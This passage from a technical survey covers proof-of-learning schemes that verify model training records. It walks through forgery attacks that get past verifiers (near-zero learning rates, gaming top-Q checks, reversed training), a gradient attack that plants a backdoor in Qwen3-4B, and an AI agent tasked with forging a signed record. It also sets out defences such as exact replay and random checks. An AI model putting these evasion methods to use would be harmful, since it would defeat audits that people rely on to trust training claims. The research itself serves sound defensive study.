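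All these experiments used k = 100. As mentioned in the previous section, Attack 2 failed on CIFAR-100 with a smaller k and δ. The altered images can't reduce the gradient to zero, partly because training software adds small constants to some calculations for stability, so the weights still move slightly and a tight δ exposes that movement. But in other tests by Fang and colleagues, their version of Attack 2 stayed within a δ of 0.008 on both CIFAR datasets. A short checkpoint interval makes the attack harder but doesn't reliably stop it.

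Fixing the dataset in advance is a better defence. Attack 2 depends on altered images, which won't match hashes the prover published before training. Zhang and colleagues concede that the attack works only if the verifier doesn't already know the dataset. They describe two hospitals that share patient data. One trains a good model, and the other claims it. A court that sees both datasets for the first time might notice that one is a doctored copy of the other. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common, and the forgery still worked when they trained honestly on one half and forged with the other.

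### Very small steps and a fixed tolerance

Altering the images serves only to make the replayed update tiny, and Fang and colleagues found a much easier way to do that. An update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so the forger can leave the gradient alone and enter a learning rate close to zero in the record. Their infinitesimal update attack has three steps:

1. Draw random initial weights and place checkpoints on the straight line from there to the stolen weights, each much less than δ from the next.
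2. Set the learning rate so low that k updates together move the weights by less than δ, whatever the gradients are.
3. Fill in the rest of the record, including the training data, with anything at all.

The forger needs the stolen weights, the architecture and a rough idea of δ, but none of the original data. If it is unsure of δ, it can put the checkpoints closer together. Each checkpoint takes one interpolation, which requires no more computation than a forward pass, and Fang and colleagues report that the attack was at least 40 times faster than Zhang's. The verifier replayed every segment, and the largest replay error was still well below a δ of 0.008 on both ResNets.

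Simple division explains why a fixed tolerance fails. Measure distances in units of d_ref and suppose the initial weights are a distance of 1 from the stolen ones. If the forger covers that distance in n equal hops, each hop is 1/n long, and

1/n < 0.008 whenever n > 125

A ResNet-20 record with one checkpoint per epoch has 200 hops between checkpoints, each 0.005 long. Saving a checkpoint every 100 training steps (k = 100) gives 780 hops of about 0.0013, and saving one every step (k = 1) gives 78,000 hops of about 0.000013.

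Lowering the tolerance δ enough to stop the forger would also reject honest records. At k = 1 the largest honest error was about 0.001, so δ has to be at least that. At δ = 0.001 the forger needs more than 1,000 hops and has 78,000 available, so the verifier would have to set δ below 0.000013 to catch the forgery. A larger k gives the forger fewer hops but also raises the honest error. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, an honest ResNet-50 record had an error of 0.33 at k = 100, and a δ large enough to accept that record would let a forger succeed in four hops.

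Besides claiming a stolen model, a forger can list any dataset in the record, because the logged data have no effect on the logged path. A developer who had secretly trained on forbidden data could commit to a permitted dataset and an agreed seed, then fabricate a path of tiny steps from the agreed initial weights to the secret model.

A learning rate near zero is at least easy to spot. If the prover must commit to the learning rate for every step before training, it can't use this version of the attack. It could still look for data that give tiny gradients, as in Attack 2, unless it has also committed to the dataset. Fang and colleagues warn that checking for straight lines would not be enough either, since a forger can choose any path whose checkpoints lie close together.

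Their own repair is to make the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. Let g be the update in the record and g′ the update the verifier gets by replaying the same segment. The verifier accepts the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where the double bars stand for length and α is a constant. Suppose a forged hop is 0.5 long and the replay moves the weights by 0.01. The two updates then differ by at least 0.49, but with α = 1 the tolerance is only 0.01, so the verifier rejects the hop. Making every hop a hundred times shorter doesn't help the forger if the replayed movement is still small in comparison. Choi and colleagues' relative error, described in the previous section, relies on the same idea.

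The rule also limits how much the replayed update can differ in direction from the logged one. With α = 1, the difference between the two updates is shorter than either of them. The smallest angle in a triangle lies opposite the shortest side, so the angle between the two updates is less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, it is less than 6 degrees. A plain δ sets no such limit for small updates, and would accept a replayed update that pointed the opposite way from the logged one.

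In tests with α = 1, this rule rejected both Attack 2 and the infinitesimal update attack on both datasets. Fang and colleagues also checked whether it penalized honest provers who take small steps, and a model trained with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual passed in all five runs.

Fang and colleagues don't claim to have found the best rule. The right α depends on the prover's hardware and software, as the right δ did. An α of 1 is also loose, since it lets a logged update differ from the replayed one by almost the length of the shorter of the two. A forger who computed a real gradient at every step could shift each step toward the stolen weights by nearly that much. This would save computation only if the forged run could be much shorter than the real one, and they didn't test this attack. They leave open whether a forger could get past even the best possible tolerance.

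There may also be cases where no tolerance works. The previous section mentioned a proof that accepting a given share of honest steps requires some minimum δ. The same paper proves in the same way that for a given kind of forger there is a maximum δ, above which the verifier accepts more false steps than it is willing to. If the maximum is smaller than the minimum, the verifier has to reject too many honest steps or accept too many false ones.

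### Controlling which steps the verifier checks

The other attack by Fang and colleagues, called blindfold top-Q, exploits the rule of replaying only the Q largest updates in each epoch. The forger needs the stolen weights, the selection rule and the value of Q. The forger places one checkpoint per epoch on the line from random initial weights to the stolen ones. Each epoch starts with Q segments of honest training at a high learning rate, which produce Q large, valid updates. The forger then interpolates from the resulting weights to the next epoch's checkpoint in steps that are all smaller than the valid updates.

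The verifier sorts the updates by size, replays the Q largest and finds nothing wrong. With Q = 5, k = 1 and 390 steps per epoch, the forger computes gradients for 1.3% of the steps and invents the rest. In the experiments, which also used Q = 5, the verifier picked the forger's five valid updates every time.

Jia and colleagues had foreseen something like this and suggested adding random checks. One random check would probably be enough to catch this forgery, because 385 of the 390 updates in each epoch are false. But a false update smaller than a fixed δ passes even if the verifier checks it, so random checks need a tolerance that scales with the update. The verifier could also keep Q secret, but a forger who suspects a higher Q can add more valid updates, though this takes more training.

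A partial check can replace a full replay only if it covers a set of updates that always includes an invalid one when the record has any. Fang and colleagues call this a representative subset. The largest updates are not such a set, because selecting updates by size ignores how they depend on one another. Choosing a representative subset would require knowing which steps of a run determined the final weights, or which steps could not have happened if earlier ones were false. Researchers who study optimizers have worked on related questions for years without an answer. Random checks will probably catch a forger with many false steps, but they can't guarantee it.

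### Records in which every step is valid

A verifier with unlimited time and a perfect tolerance would defeat all these attacks, but it would still accept a stochastic spoof. If someone who holds the stolen weights can find real training steps that lead to them, and can do so for less than the cost of training, then replay has nothing to detect. The protocol relies on this being impossible. Fang and colleagues call this the cheapness assumption and state it as follows. For any method F that takes a dataset D and final weights W_T and returns a valid record,

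expected cost of F(D, W_T) ≥ expected cost of an honest record

The costs are averages because both training and forging involve chance.

Proving this is an open problem because nobody knows how much having the final weights of a training run helps in finding a valid path to them. Fang and colleagues compare the task to knowledge transfer, which means training one network to imitate another. Most existing transfer methods carry over only the model's behaviour on the kind of data it was trained for, whereas a forger has to reproduce every weight.

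They do prove some conditions that a forging method requiring little computation would have to meet, though these don't rule out such a method. Suppose honest runs take 100 units of computation on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a forging method always takes 50. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, at most (5/50)² = 1% of honest runs can take that little. The forger's records would therefore come from a group that honest training reaches at most 1% of the time, and a verifier might be able to learn what such records look like and treat them with suspicion. Someone who trained honestly, over and over, until a run took only 50 units would need at least 109 runs for a two-in-three chance of success.

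Fang and colleagues tried to forge a training record. Independent ResNet-20 training runs end with weight vectors about 71 apart, though each vector is only about 55 long. A forger therefore can't count on reaching the stolen weights by luck, and has to use its knowledge of them to steer training towards them.

Fang and colleagues tested whether a forger could steer training toward a stolen model by choosing the order of the training examples. They trained a randomly initialized network for one step on a single image and measured whether it had moved closer to the stolen model. They repeated this for every image in the training set, and none brought the network closer. The same was true of a network that had already trained for 200 epochs on labels supplied by the stolen model. Because the update for a batch is the average of the updates for its images, they conclude that no reordering could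 help at these points.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the target is 10 units to the east. One image moves the weights 1 unit east and 5 north, and another moves them 1 east and 5 south. Either step alone leaves the network farther from the target, at about 10.3 units. The average of the two steps is 1 unit due east, which leaves it 9 units away. In a space with 270,000 dimensions, single-image updates can veer sideways in many directions. The experiment suggests that reordering is difficult, but ruling it out would require testing batches.

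A forger can also make up the data. Fang and colleagues alternated between adjusting synthetic images to bring the network closer to the stolen model and training the network on them normally. Lowering either the distance to the stolen model or the training loss often raised the other. The forger can't add the distance to the loss without listing the stolen weights among its settings.

In one test, the forger could even use a dishonest optimizer, which the protocol forbids. This optimizer combines several recent updates in whatever proportions bring the network closest to the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily, but it was still well above zero after 200 epochs, as many as honest training takes.

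On this evidence, Fang and colleagues believe that no method that takes little computation exists at present, but they grant that someone may find one. Their tests covered a handful of strategies on small image classifiers, so they only weakly support an assumption on which every claim of precedence depends. Still, every successful forgery described so far exploits the tolerance or the choice of steps to check, and none consists entirely of valid steps.

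### Checking the path without the data

Replay requires the prover to show at least some of its training data. Yunpeng Liu and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this in *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (2023). Their verifier sees only the checkpoints and tests six statistical properties of the path they form. Liu and colleagues assume that the forger has at most about a tenth as much data as the owner and doesn't know the owner's initial weights.

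Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, consider a stronger forger, who has the full dataset and knows all the training settings, including the seed. This forger works backwards from the stolen weights, training on wrongly labelled data to make the model worse and adding a penalty that pulls the weights toward the owner's initial weights. In reverse order, the result looks like a model that starts from random weights and improves. A large penalty shortens the path, so the forgery takes less computation than training.

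They tried this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional image classifier, saving a checkpoint every five epochs. The honest and forged paths scored the same on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller for an honest run, but it was 0.021 for the honest path and 0.019 for the forged one. This is a single comparison with a small margin, and the original scheme saves a checkpoint every epoch. But it does show that the scheme is unsafe if owners save checkpoints less often and forgers can get the data, and both are common in practice.

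Chang and colleagues then try to replace the cycle of new checks and new attacks with a general analysis. They leave out records with the wrong format or suspicious initial weights, which verifiers can already detect, and sort the remaining forgeries into two classes. In an algorithm manipulation attack, the data are real, but the forger has rigged the training program to move toward the stolen weights whatever the data are. Examples include the infinitesimal update attack and a program that adds the distance from the stolen weights to its loss. In a data fabrication attack, the program is legitimate, but the data that would produce the path don't exist or look nothing like real data. Examples include the backward path and plain interpolation with a legitimate program.

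Jia and colleagues accept only algorithms from a known list, so they would reject a program whose loss function contains the stolen weights. Chang and colleagues assume that provers submit executable programs, which a verifier can run but can't easily understand. This makes forgery easier, so they treat programs that contain the stolen weights as a serious threat.

In both classes, they argue, the path contains less information about real data than an honest path would. For rigged programs they prove this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the learning rate is practically zero, for example, the path is the same for every dataset and reveals nothing about the data. Nobody can measure mutual information directly for hundreds of checkpoints with hundreds of thousands of weights each, so their verifier tries to reconstruct the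 data from the path and sees how good the result is:

1. It creates a small set of synthetic images.
2. It picks a stretch of the prover's path, loads the first checkpoint, and runs the prover's program on the synthetic images.
3. It measures how far the result is from the checkpoint at the end of the stretch and adjusts the images to reduce that distance. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 300 rounds.
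4. It trains three new networks on the finished images and tests them on real ones.

Steps 1 to 3 are called trajectory matching, which other researchers developed to compress large datasets into small ones. If rival provers claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the one whose synthetic images give the highest average accuracy.

Chang and colleagues tested this against seven forged records for each combination of network and dataset. They divide the accuracy from the honest record by the accuracy from a forged one, so a ratio below 1 means that the forger wins. These are the lowest ratios among the seven, by number of synthetic images:

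| | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.19 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 1.07 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | – | 0.94 | 1.09 | – |
| CIFAR-100, small network | – | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | – | – | 1.26 | 1.41 |

With the largest image sets, the honest record always beat the forgeries, but with smaller sets at least one forgery often beat it. On CIFAR-10 the margin was thin even at 500 images, with a ratio of 1.07 (for example, 32.1% accuracy against 30%). The margins were wider for larger networks and harder datasets, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect a large model. But Chang and colleagues didn't test language models. Most trajectory-matching methods are for images, and they would take a lot of computation on a model with billions of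 weights.

The forgeries that came closest to winning mostly came from programs that included the stolen weights in their loss. Such a program still learns from real data, so its path contains information about that data. Interpolated paths were much easier to tell apart from genuine ones, with ratios of up to 10.8.

The proof assumes that no training program can reach the stolen weights with less computation than the owner used unless it makes use of those weights. It also assumes that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than running the training step once. This second assumption resembles the cheapness assumption, applied to single steps, and Chang and colleagues support it with the general observation that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. As with reversed training, it sets no minimum on the computation needed to forge the whole record.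 By Zhang's own count, the forgeries took 31 gradients per step, but they still required less computation than the original training because they had fewer steps.

The verifier also needs real test data of the same kind as the owner's training data, and rival records to compare. The method ranks records but sets no pass mark, so a thief whose victim never comes forward would win by default, and a client or regulator with a single record would learn little from its score. All seven forgeries were made without this test in mind. A forger who knows about it could run the same trajectory matching on its own record and adjust the path until the synthetic images score well. Chang and colleagues did not measure how much work that would take.

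## Making the re-run exact and the checking cheaper

Forgers have kept the errors from false steps within the verifier's tolerance, or put false steps where they knew nobody would check. If the verifier's re-run matched the prover's run to the last bit, the tolerance could be zero, and a single false step would produce a hash different from the verifier's. Choosing at random which steps to check would address the second method, provided the checks are cheap enough that someone will pay for them.

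### Making two GPUs agree

Rounding differences between GPUs start in the last digits of a number. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and round back after every layer. The rounding removes the extra digits, where most of the differences occur. In their tests, both parties used 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits.

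Rounding alone doesn't make the re-run exact. Suppose both parties round to three decimals, and the trainer's GPU gives 0.12449999 where the auditor's gives 0.12450001. The trainer gets 0.124, the auditor gets 0.125, and the runs diverge. The trainer therefore also logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way, in this case down to 0.124.

The auditor must not copy every decision, however. If the trainer computes 0.12399999 and the auditor computes 0.12400001, both values round to 0.124, but the trainer rounds up and the auditor rounds down. If the auditor copied "up", it would get 0.125. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" for any value already very close to a number in the coarser format. The cut-off varies by layer, because the long sums in some layers differ more between GPUs.

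With this log, every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights. The two tests were training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from scratch for 100 epochs and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor, using a prototype not optimized for speed.

Even after compression, the log took up 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. The full log for ResNet-50's run of about 78,200 steps would fill about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 92 megabytes. Almost none of the log is needed, since the auditor corrected only about 25 of some 456 million logged decisions per step, but nobody can yet predict which decisions will need correcting.

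The rounding log is worth having because it makes the re-run exact, not because it saves storage. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the log for GPT-2 is 140 times smaller than a record that saves the model at every step, which they put at 2.78 gigabytes per step. That comparison favors the log, because a prover can save less data, and less often. The weights alone take up 0.47 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, so saving them every 100 steps takes only 4.7 megabytes per step on average, less than the log.

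A dishonest trainer can also manipulate the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find the values where the auditor will copy its rounding decision and round each one either way. With n such values, it can choose among 2^n models. Srivastava and colleagues reply that such values are rare and that all these models come from the agreed data and settings. The values are rare within a step, but at 25 per step the ResNet-50 run has nearly two million of them. The better defence is that each choice changes only the last digits of a number. In their tests, rounding differences changed the final model much less than reshuffling the data did, so a client who would accept any data order has little reason to object. Those tests used only the differences that arise from ordinary hardware, and a trainer that picks them deliberately might change the model more.

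Coarser rounding would leave less to manipulate. With rounding to 27 bits instead of 32, the auditor had nothing to correct in either test. The models' loss hardly changed, but training took longer.

### Settling a dispute with a weak referee

Once honest runs match exactly, a third party can settle a dispute without repeating the whole run. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor retrains the whole model. If the auditor's Merkle root differs from the trainer's, the two parties search for the point where their runs diverge, and a judge who can run about one epoch decides who is right. A trainer that refuses to answer in time fails the audit.

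Suppose the run has 1,000,000 steps and both parties keep a hash of the weights after every step. They agree on the weights at the start and disagree at the end. The judge asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the search continues in the second half, and if they differ, it continues in the first. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so 20 rounds are enough, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The parties then agree on the weights before one step and disagree on the weights after it, so anyone who can run that step can tell who is wrong.

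Re-running a single training step of a large model still takes more computation than many referees can manage. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) reduce the referee's work to one operation within the step. Most of them work at Gensyn, which is building a network of GPUs whose owners need not trust one another. In their approach, called refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest. If all the trainers collude on the same wrong weights, there is no dispute and the client never finds out.

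Verde searches in fewer, larger rounds than the halving method because hashing a model after every step takes too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter language model on an ordinary processor. A million such hashes, one after another, would take 174 days. In Verde, trainers save checkpoints at wide intervals and send the referee all the hashes at once.

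With 100 hashes per round, three rounds narrow a dispute over a million steps to a single step. The first round narrows it to 10,000 steps. In the second, the trainers re-run those steps and hash every hundredth one, which narrows it to 100 steps. In the third, they re-run those 100 and hash every one. Each trainer repeats 10,100 steps in total, about 1% of the run. The first round's 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model.

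In the second phase, the referee finds the first operation in the disputed step on which the trainers disagree. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. Each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation and sends the referee the list of hashes. At the first operation where the lists differ, the trainers started from the same inputs but report different outputs, so the referee runs that operation to see which output is right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The hash of each checkpoint is the Merkle root of these operation hashes, so a trainer can't commit to one version of the step in the first phase and show another in the second.

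Arun and colleagues make the runs match without a rounding log. Their software library, RepOps, performs every addition in the same order on every GPU. With it, large matrix products took up to 30% longer, and training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about 60% longer. A client who hires two trainers therefore pays for the equivalent of a little over three ordinary runs. RepOps covers only the operations its developers have rewritten, so far those used in the Llama models and one small older language model.

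Exact replay defeats the forgeries that relied on tolerance, including the one with near-zero learning rates, if the two sides have agreed on the settings. But both schemes require a second full training run, and the auditor or rival trainer sees the data and the weights. A developer who wants to prove something about its own best model probably won't accept that, though a client who outsources a modest job may.

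### Replaying 1% of steps while training runs

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, avoids both the second run and the disclosure. A program on the trainer's machine monitors the training, re-runs about 1% of the steps as they happen, and writes the results into a signed record. Outsiders only have to read the record, and a single processor core is enough for that. The re-runs use the same hardware as the training, so rounding differences cause much less trouble.

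The record opens with a hash of the initial weights and optimizer state, a hash of the compiled code that performs one training step, and a random number that is valid for one run only. For every step, the program then does the following:

1. Before the step, it records a short summary of the weights, another of the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records new summaries of the weights and the optimizer state.
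3. It hashes all of this together with the previous record and turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at most 0.01, the step must be replayed.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared code again from the same starting point. It compares the summary of the weights, the whole optimizer state, and one weight chosen at random.

Each entry contains a hash of the one before it. The program signs each entry with a key that it uses once, then hashes that key to get the next one. Anyone who alters or removes an old entry breaks the chain. The trainer can't limit its cheating to unchecked steps, because it commits to the result before the draw in point 3.

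The summary of the weights, called a sketch, has to be quick enough to compute at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix of random numbers and hashes the result. This reduces every row of weights to a few numbers. Suppose a row has two weights, 3 and 1, and the sketch multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results:

0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.6

If the trainer changes only one of the weights, the sum changes, so to keep it at 2.6 the trainer has to change both, for example to 7 and −2. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers per row, a change it misses must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. Having to alter more weights makes the random comparison in point 4 more likely to hit one of them.

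Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false steps passes with probability at most c^k, where c is a fixed number below 1. A smaller c gives stronger protection. The program catches a false optimizer state, or false weights that change the sketch, whenever it replays the step, so the protection against either is the same as with any random check of 1% of steps.

The guarantee is much weaker against a trainer who hides its changes from the sketch. Suppose a model has a billion weights and the sketch keeps 20 numbers per row. The smallest invisible change alters 21 weights, and the program finds it only if it replays that step and compares one of those 21. The chance is 0.01 · 21 / 1,000,000,000, or about 2 in 10 billion. Training on undeclared data normally changes weights in every row, so detection is more likely. If each row has 2,000 weights, an invisible change to every row alters at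 least about 1% of all weights, and the chance of detection is at least 1 in 10,000 per false step.

In experiments the system did far better than this worst case. It detected added, removed and swapped training sequences almost every time, whenever there were as many as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. These changes were spread evenly over the run, so the program had many chances to find one. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch. They tried only a few search methods and found no change that both mattered and escaped detection.

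The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, which was divided between two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system suits divided runs because it can copy the optimizer state out of GPU memory while the GPUs wait for data from each other. Developers of the largest models use many thousands of GPUs, and nobody has tried the system at that scale.

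The record contains only a hash of the training code, so the trainer can keep its method secret. The verifier learns that the same code ran throughout and that the code is too small to hide a dataset. It doesn't learn what objective the code optimized unless the trainer reveals the code and lets the verifier recompute the hash.

### Whether the trainer can tamper with the checking program

All of this depends on secret keys inside a program running on the suspected party's machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling it so that the machine's owner can run it but, they hope, can't extract the keys or change what it does. They call this an engineering assumption.

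If the assumption fails, nothing else in the design prevents forgery. A trainer with the keys could sign an entirely invented record. Even without the keys, a trainer could cheat by finding out whether a step will be checked before committing to it. If the draw selected a false step for checking, the trainer could change one word in the batch and draw again. Since 99% of steps go unchecked, this would take about 1.01 attempts per false step on average.

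The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the compiled program to an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to work out the algorithm and forge a valid record. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. A determined trainer could spend months on the task with full control of the machine, and would only have to succeed once. The checking program also must share a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference "best-effort".

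Their soundness proof assumes that the program proves cryptographically that it ran correctly, for instance by running inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. But the time and memory figures come from a version that relies on obfuscation instead, so nobody has yet shown a system with both the proven security and the low time and memory use. The obfuscated version seems good enough for the public leaderboard of research models that Liu and Sharma run, where a cheat gains little, but it's hard to recommend when millions of dollars depend on the answer.

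### Random checks by outsiders

Another way to save money is to have outsiders replay only a small part of the training. In OVIG, Su and colleagues have a committee replay a random selection of intervals after the provider has committed to its checkpoints. The committee members use whatever GPUs they have, so they need a tolerance, which they apply to gradients rather than to the distance between two sets of weights. They compute the gradient on the same batch at both the provider's weights and the replayed weights, then compare the two number by number.

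To set the limits, someone trains honestly for a few intervals before the job starts, replays them on different GPUs, and records the largest difference for each number in the gradient. Sorting these differences gives a profile in which half lie below one value, 90% below another, and so on. Su and colleagues triple every value in the profile to get the limits, and the committee rejects an interval if the interval's profile exceeds them at any point.

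A profile can show a large change in a few places that a single distance would hide. Suppose a gradient has 25 million numbers and honest noise changes each by 0.001, giving an overall distance of 5. If a cheat changes one number by 1, the distance rises only to 5.1, but the largest difference rises from 0.001 to 1. To save time, Su and colleagues check only a random sample of 200,000 numbers, which would usually miss a single altered number.

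They tested the method against a provider who knows the rules. At each step this provider adds a second gradient, which pushes chosen predictions toward a wrong answer, and makes it as large as the check allows. With no check at all, the attack changed 86% of the chosen predictions in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The table shows how often it succeeded when the verifier used a tolerance on the distance between weights instead, as in the original proof-of-learning protocol:

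| Steps between checkpoints | 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Because OVIG works with long intervals, the provider can store fewer checkpoints. For a million-step run that trains 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. If a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals, total computation is 14.3% higher than for unverified training. Su and colleagues estimate that the rounding-log method of Srivastava and colleagues would need over a thousand times as much storage for this job, because it logs decisions throughout the model even when most of the weights stay fixed.

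OVIG's limits are not proven to hold, and the profile may not suit a different model or training method. Honest runs rarely failed in the tests, however. With limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems, the committee wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals trained on general instructions, the worst result of any such change. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state and assume that most of the committee is honest.

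*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statistics could replace some of the replay. The verifier first trains its own reference model, then compares simple statistics of the gradients at each step, such as their size and spread, with those the prover reports. This can expose crude tampering. For example, if a prover flips the sign of 30% of the gradient's entries, the share of the gradient that points in a consistent direction drops to about 16% of its value in honest training.

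In the test of invented training, the forgers stopped training early and filled the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of their own genuine statistics. None of the three detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried could tell these records from honest ones much better than chance. Replaying ten random segments caught every run in which half the training was invented and nearly all of those in which 30% was. When 10% was invented, between 31% and 49% of the runs passed, depending on the model. The verifier would have to replay 29 segments to catch 95% of runs with 10% invented.

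The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the reference run is itself a full training run. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the exact times mean little for larger ones, but on this evidence a verifier should skip the statistics and use its compute for replay.

SciCheck also shows why random checks benefit from exact replay. Training its image classifier twice on the same GPU gave different results, so the verifier had to accept some mismatch. In one case the tolerance was 65% of the distance the weights had moved during a segment. A forger who stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment passed with an error of 58%, which exact replay would have caught.

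In SciCheck, the prover commits to its checkpoints at the end of each epoch, learns which segments the verifier will check, and deletes the checkpoints for the others. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the verifier always checks exactly ten segments per run, a prover who has seen all ten chosen can fake the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of being checked, so that the prover can learn nothing about later checks from earlier ones.

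### When penalties make cheating unprofitable

Random checks will sometimes miss a cheat, so Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, settle for making cheating unprofitable. They want blockchains to reward people for training models instead of solving pointless puzzles. That means paying strangers for work that would take too much computation to check in full. They call a scheme incentive-secure if a prover can't gain by skipping some of the computation.

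In this scheme, the system assigns the random seeds and the verifier replays randomly chosen stages. A prover who skips more work saves more money but is more likely to be caught. The seeds can include the prover's identity, so a record copied from someone else has the wrong seeds. The verifier needs to repeat little of the run. If the prover puts down a deposit about as large as its reward, the amount of checking doesn't grow with the number of epochs. Without a deposit, it grows with the logarithm of that number, so a run of 10,000 epochs needs about twice as much checking as a run of 100.

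Zhao and colleagues also deal with lazy verifiers. If nearly every prover is honest, a verifier can approve every proof without checking it and almost never be wrong. Their "capture-the-flag" protocol makes checking worthwhile for verifiers even when no prover cheats.

Su and colleagues give a formula for when a rational provider will be honest:

(p − f) · (R + L) > S + (1 − p) · V

Here p is the chance of catching a provider that cheats, f is the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, and R is the payment for the job. L is the penalty, S is what the provider saves by cheating, and V is whatever else it gains if the cheating succeeds. If p is no larger than f, no penalty is high enough to deter cheating, because honest providers are punished at least as often as dishonest ones. Exact replay also helps here because it brings f close to zero.

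Suppose a job pays $1,000, cheating saves $600, and the verifier catches 30% of cheats and rejects 0.5% of honest work. If saving money is the only motive, V is zero and a penalty of about $1,030 is enough. If the cheat also lets the provider make a false claim that wins a $10 million contract, the penalty would have to be about $23.7 million. Few providers could put down a deposit that large, and raising the fine does little to deter a provider that can't pay it.

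Incentive security, as Zhao and colleagues define it, covers only the gain from skipping computation. A provider that plants a backdoor may skip none, and may need to falsify only a small part of the run. For the million-step job described above, with 5% of the intervals checked, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $493. A provider that tampers with a single interval has a 5% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of about $25. That may deter a provider that wants to save on GPU rental, but not one that expects to profit from the backdoor.

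Better detection helps much more than a higher penalty. If the verifier in the $10 million example caught 99% of cheats, a penalty of about $101,000 would be enough. But it would have to replay 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of finding a single false interval.

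## Checking which data were used and which were not

Exact replay can confirm that each logged batch leads from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the prover trained on that batch, because a different batch might lead to the same checkpoint. The numbers in a record can therefore all be correct even if the prover trained on different data from those listed.

Proving that an example was not used in training is harder than proving that it was, because the prover has to account for every step rather than just point to the steps that used the example. The verifier also has to rule out that any logged batches were substituted for the real ones.

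### Swapping the data and keeping the checkpoints

Data forging means replacing the data in a training record with other data that yield nearly the same weight updates. The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Under European privacy law, people can ask a company to delete their data. The rigorous response is to retrain the model without the data, which takes a lot of computation. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues ask whether a training record could prove that a company had retrained this way, and conclude that it could not.

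The forgers in the earlier sections had stolen a finished model and had to invent the training steps that led to it. A company that wants to avoid retraining already has a genuine record with every checkpoint, so it can keep them all and change only the recorded batches that contained the deleted example.

A substitute batch is easy to find because each update is an average over many examples, and averages of large samples tend to be alike. Let μ be the average update over everything the data source could produce, σ² the total variance of updates from single examples, and g the update from a random batch of b examples. Then

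P(‖g − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (b · ε²)

If σ² is 1, b is 10,000 and ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 1/25, so at least 96% of batches give an update within 0.05 of the average. Two batches with no examples in common then give updates within 0.1 of each other at least 92% of the time. Larger batches bring the updates closer still.

From this, Thudi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged using a completely different dataset. The forger must be free to choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the batches may have to be enormous, and because the forgeable dataset is the enlarged one, which need not be the one a company has already trained on.

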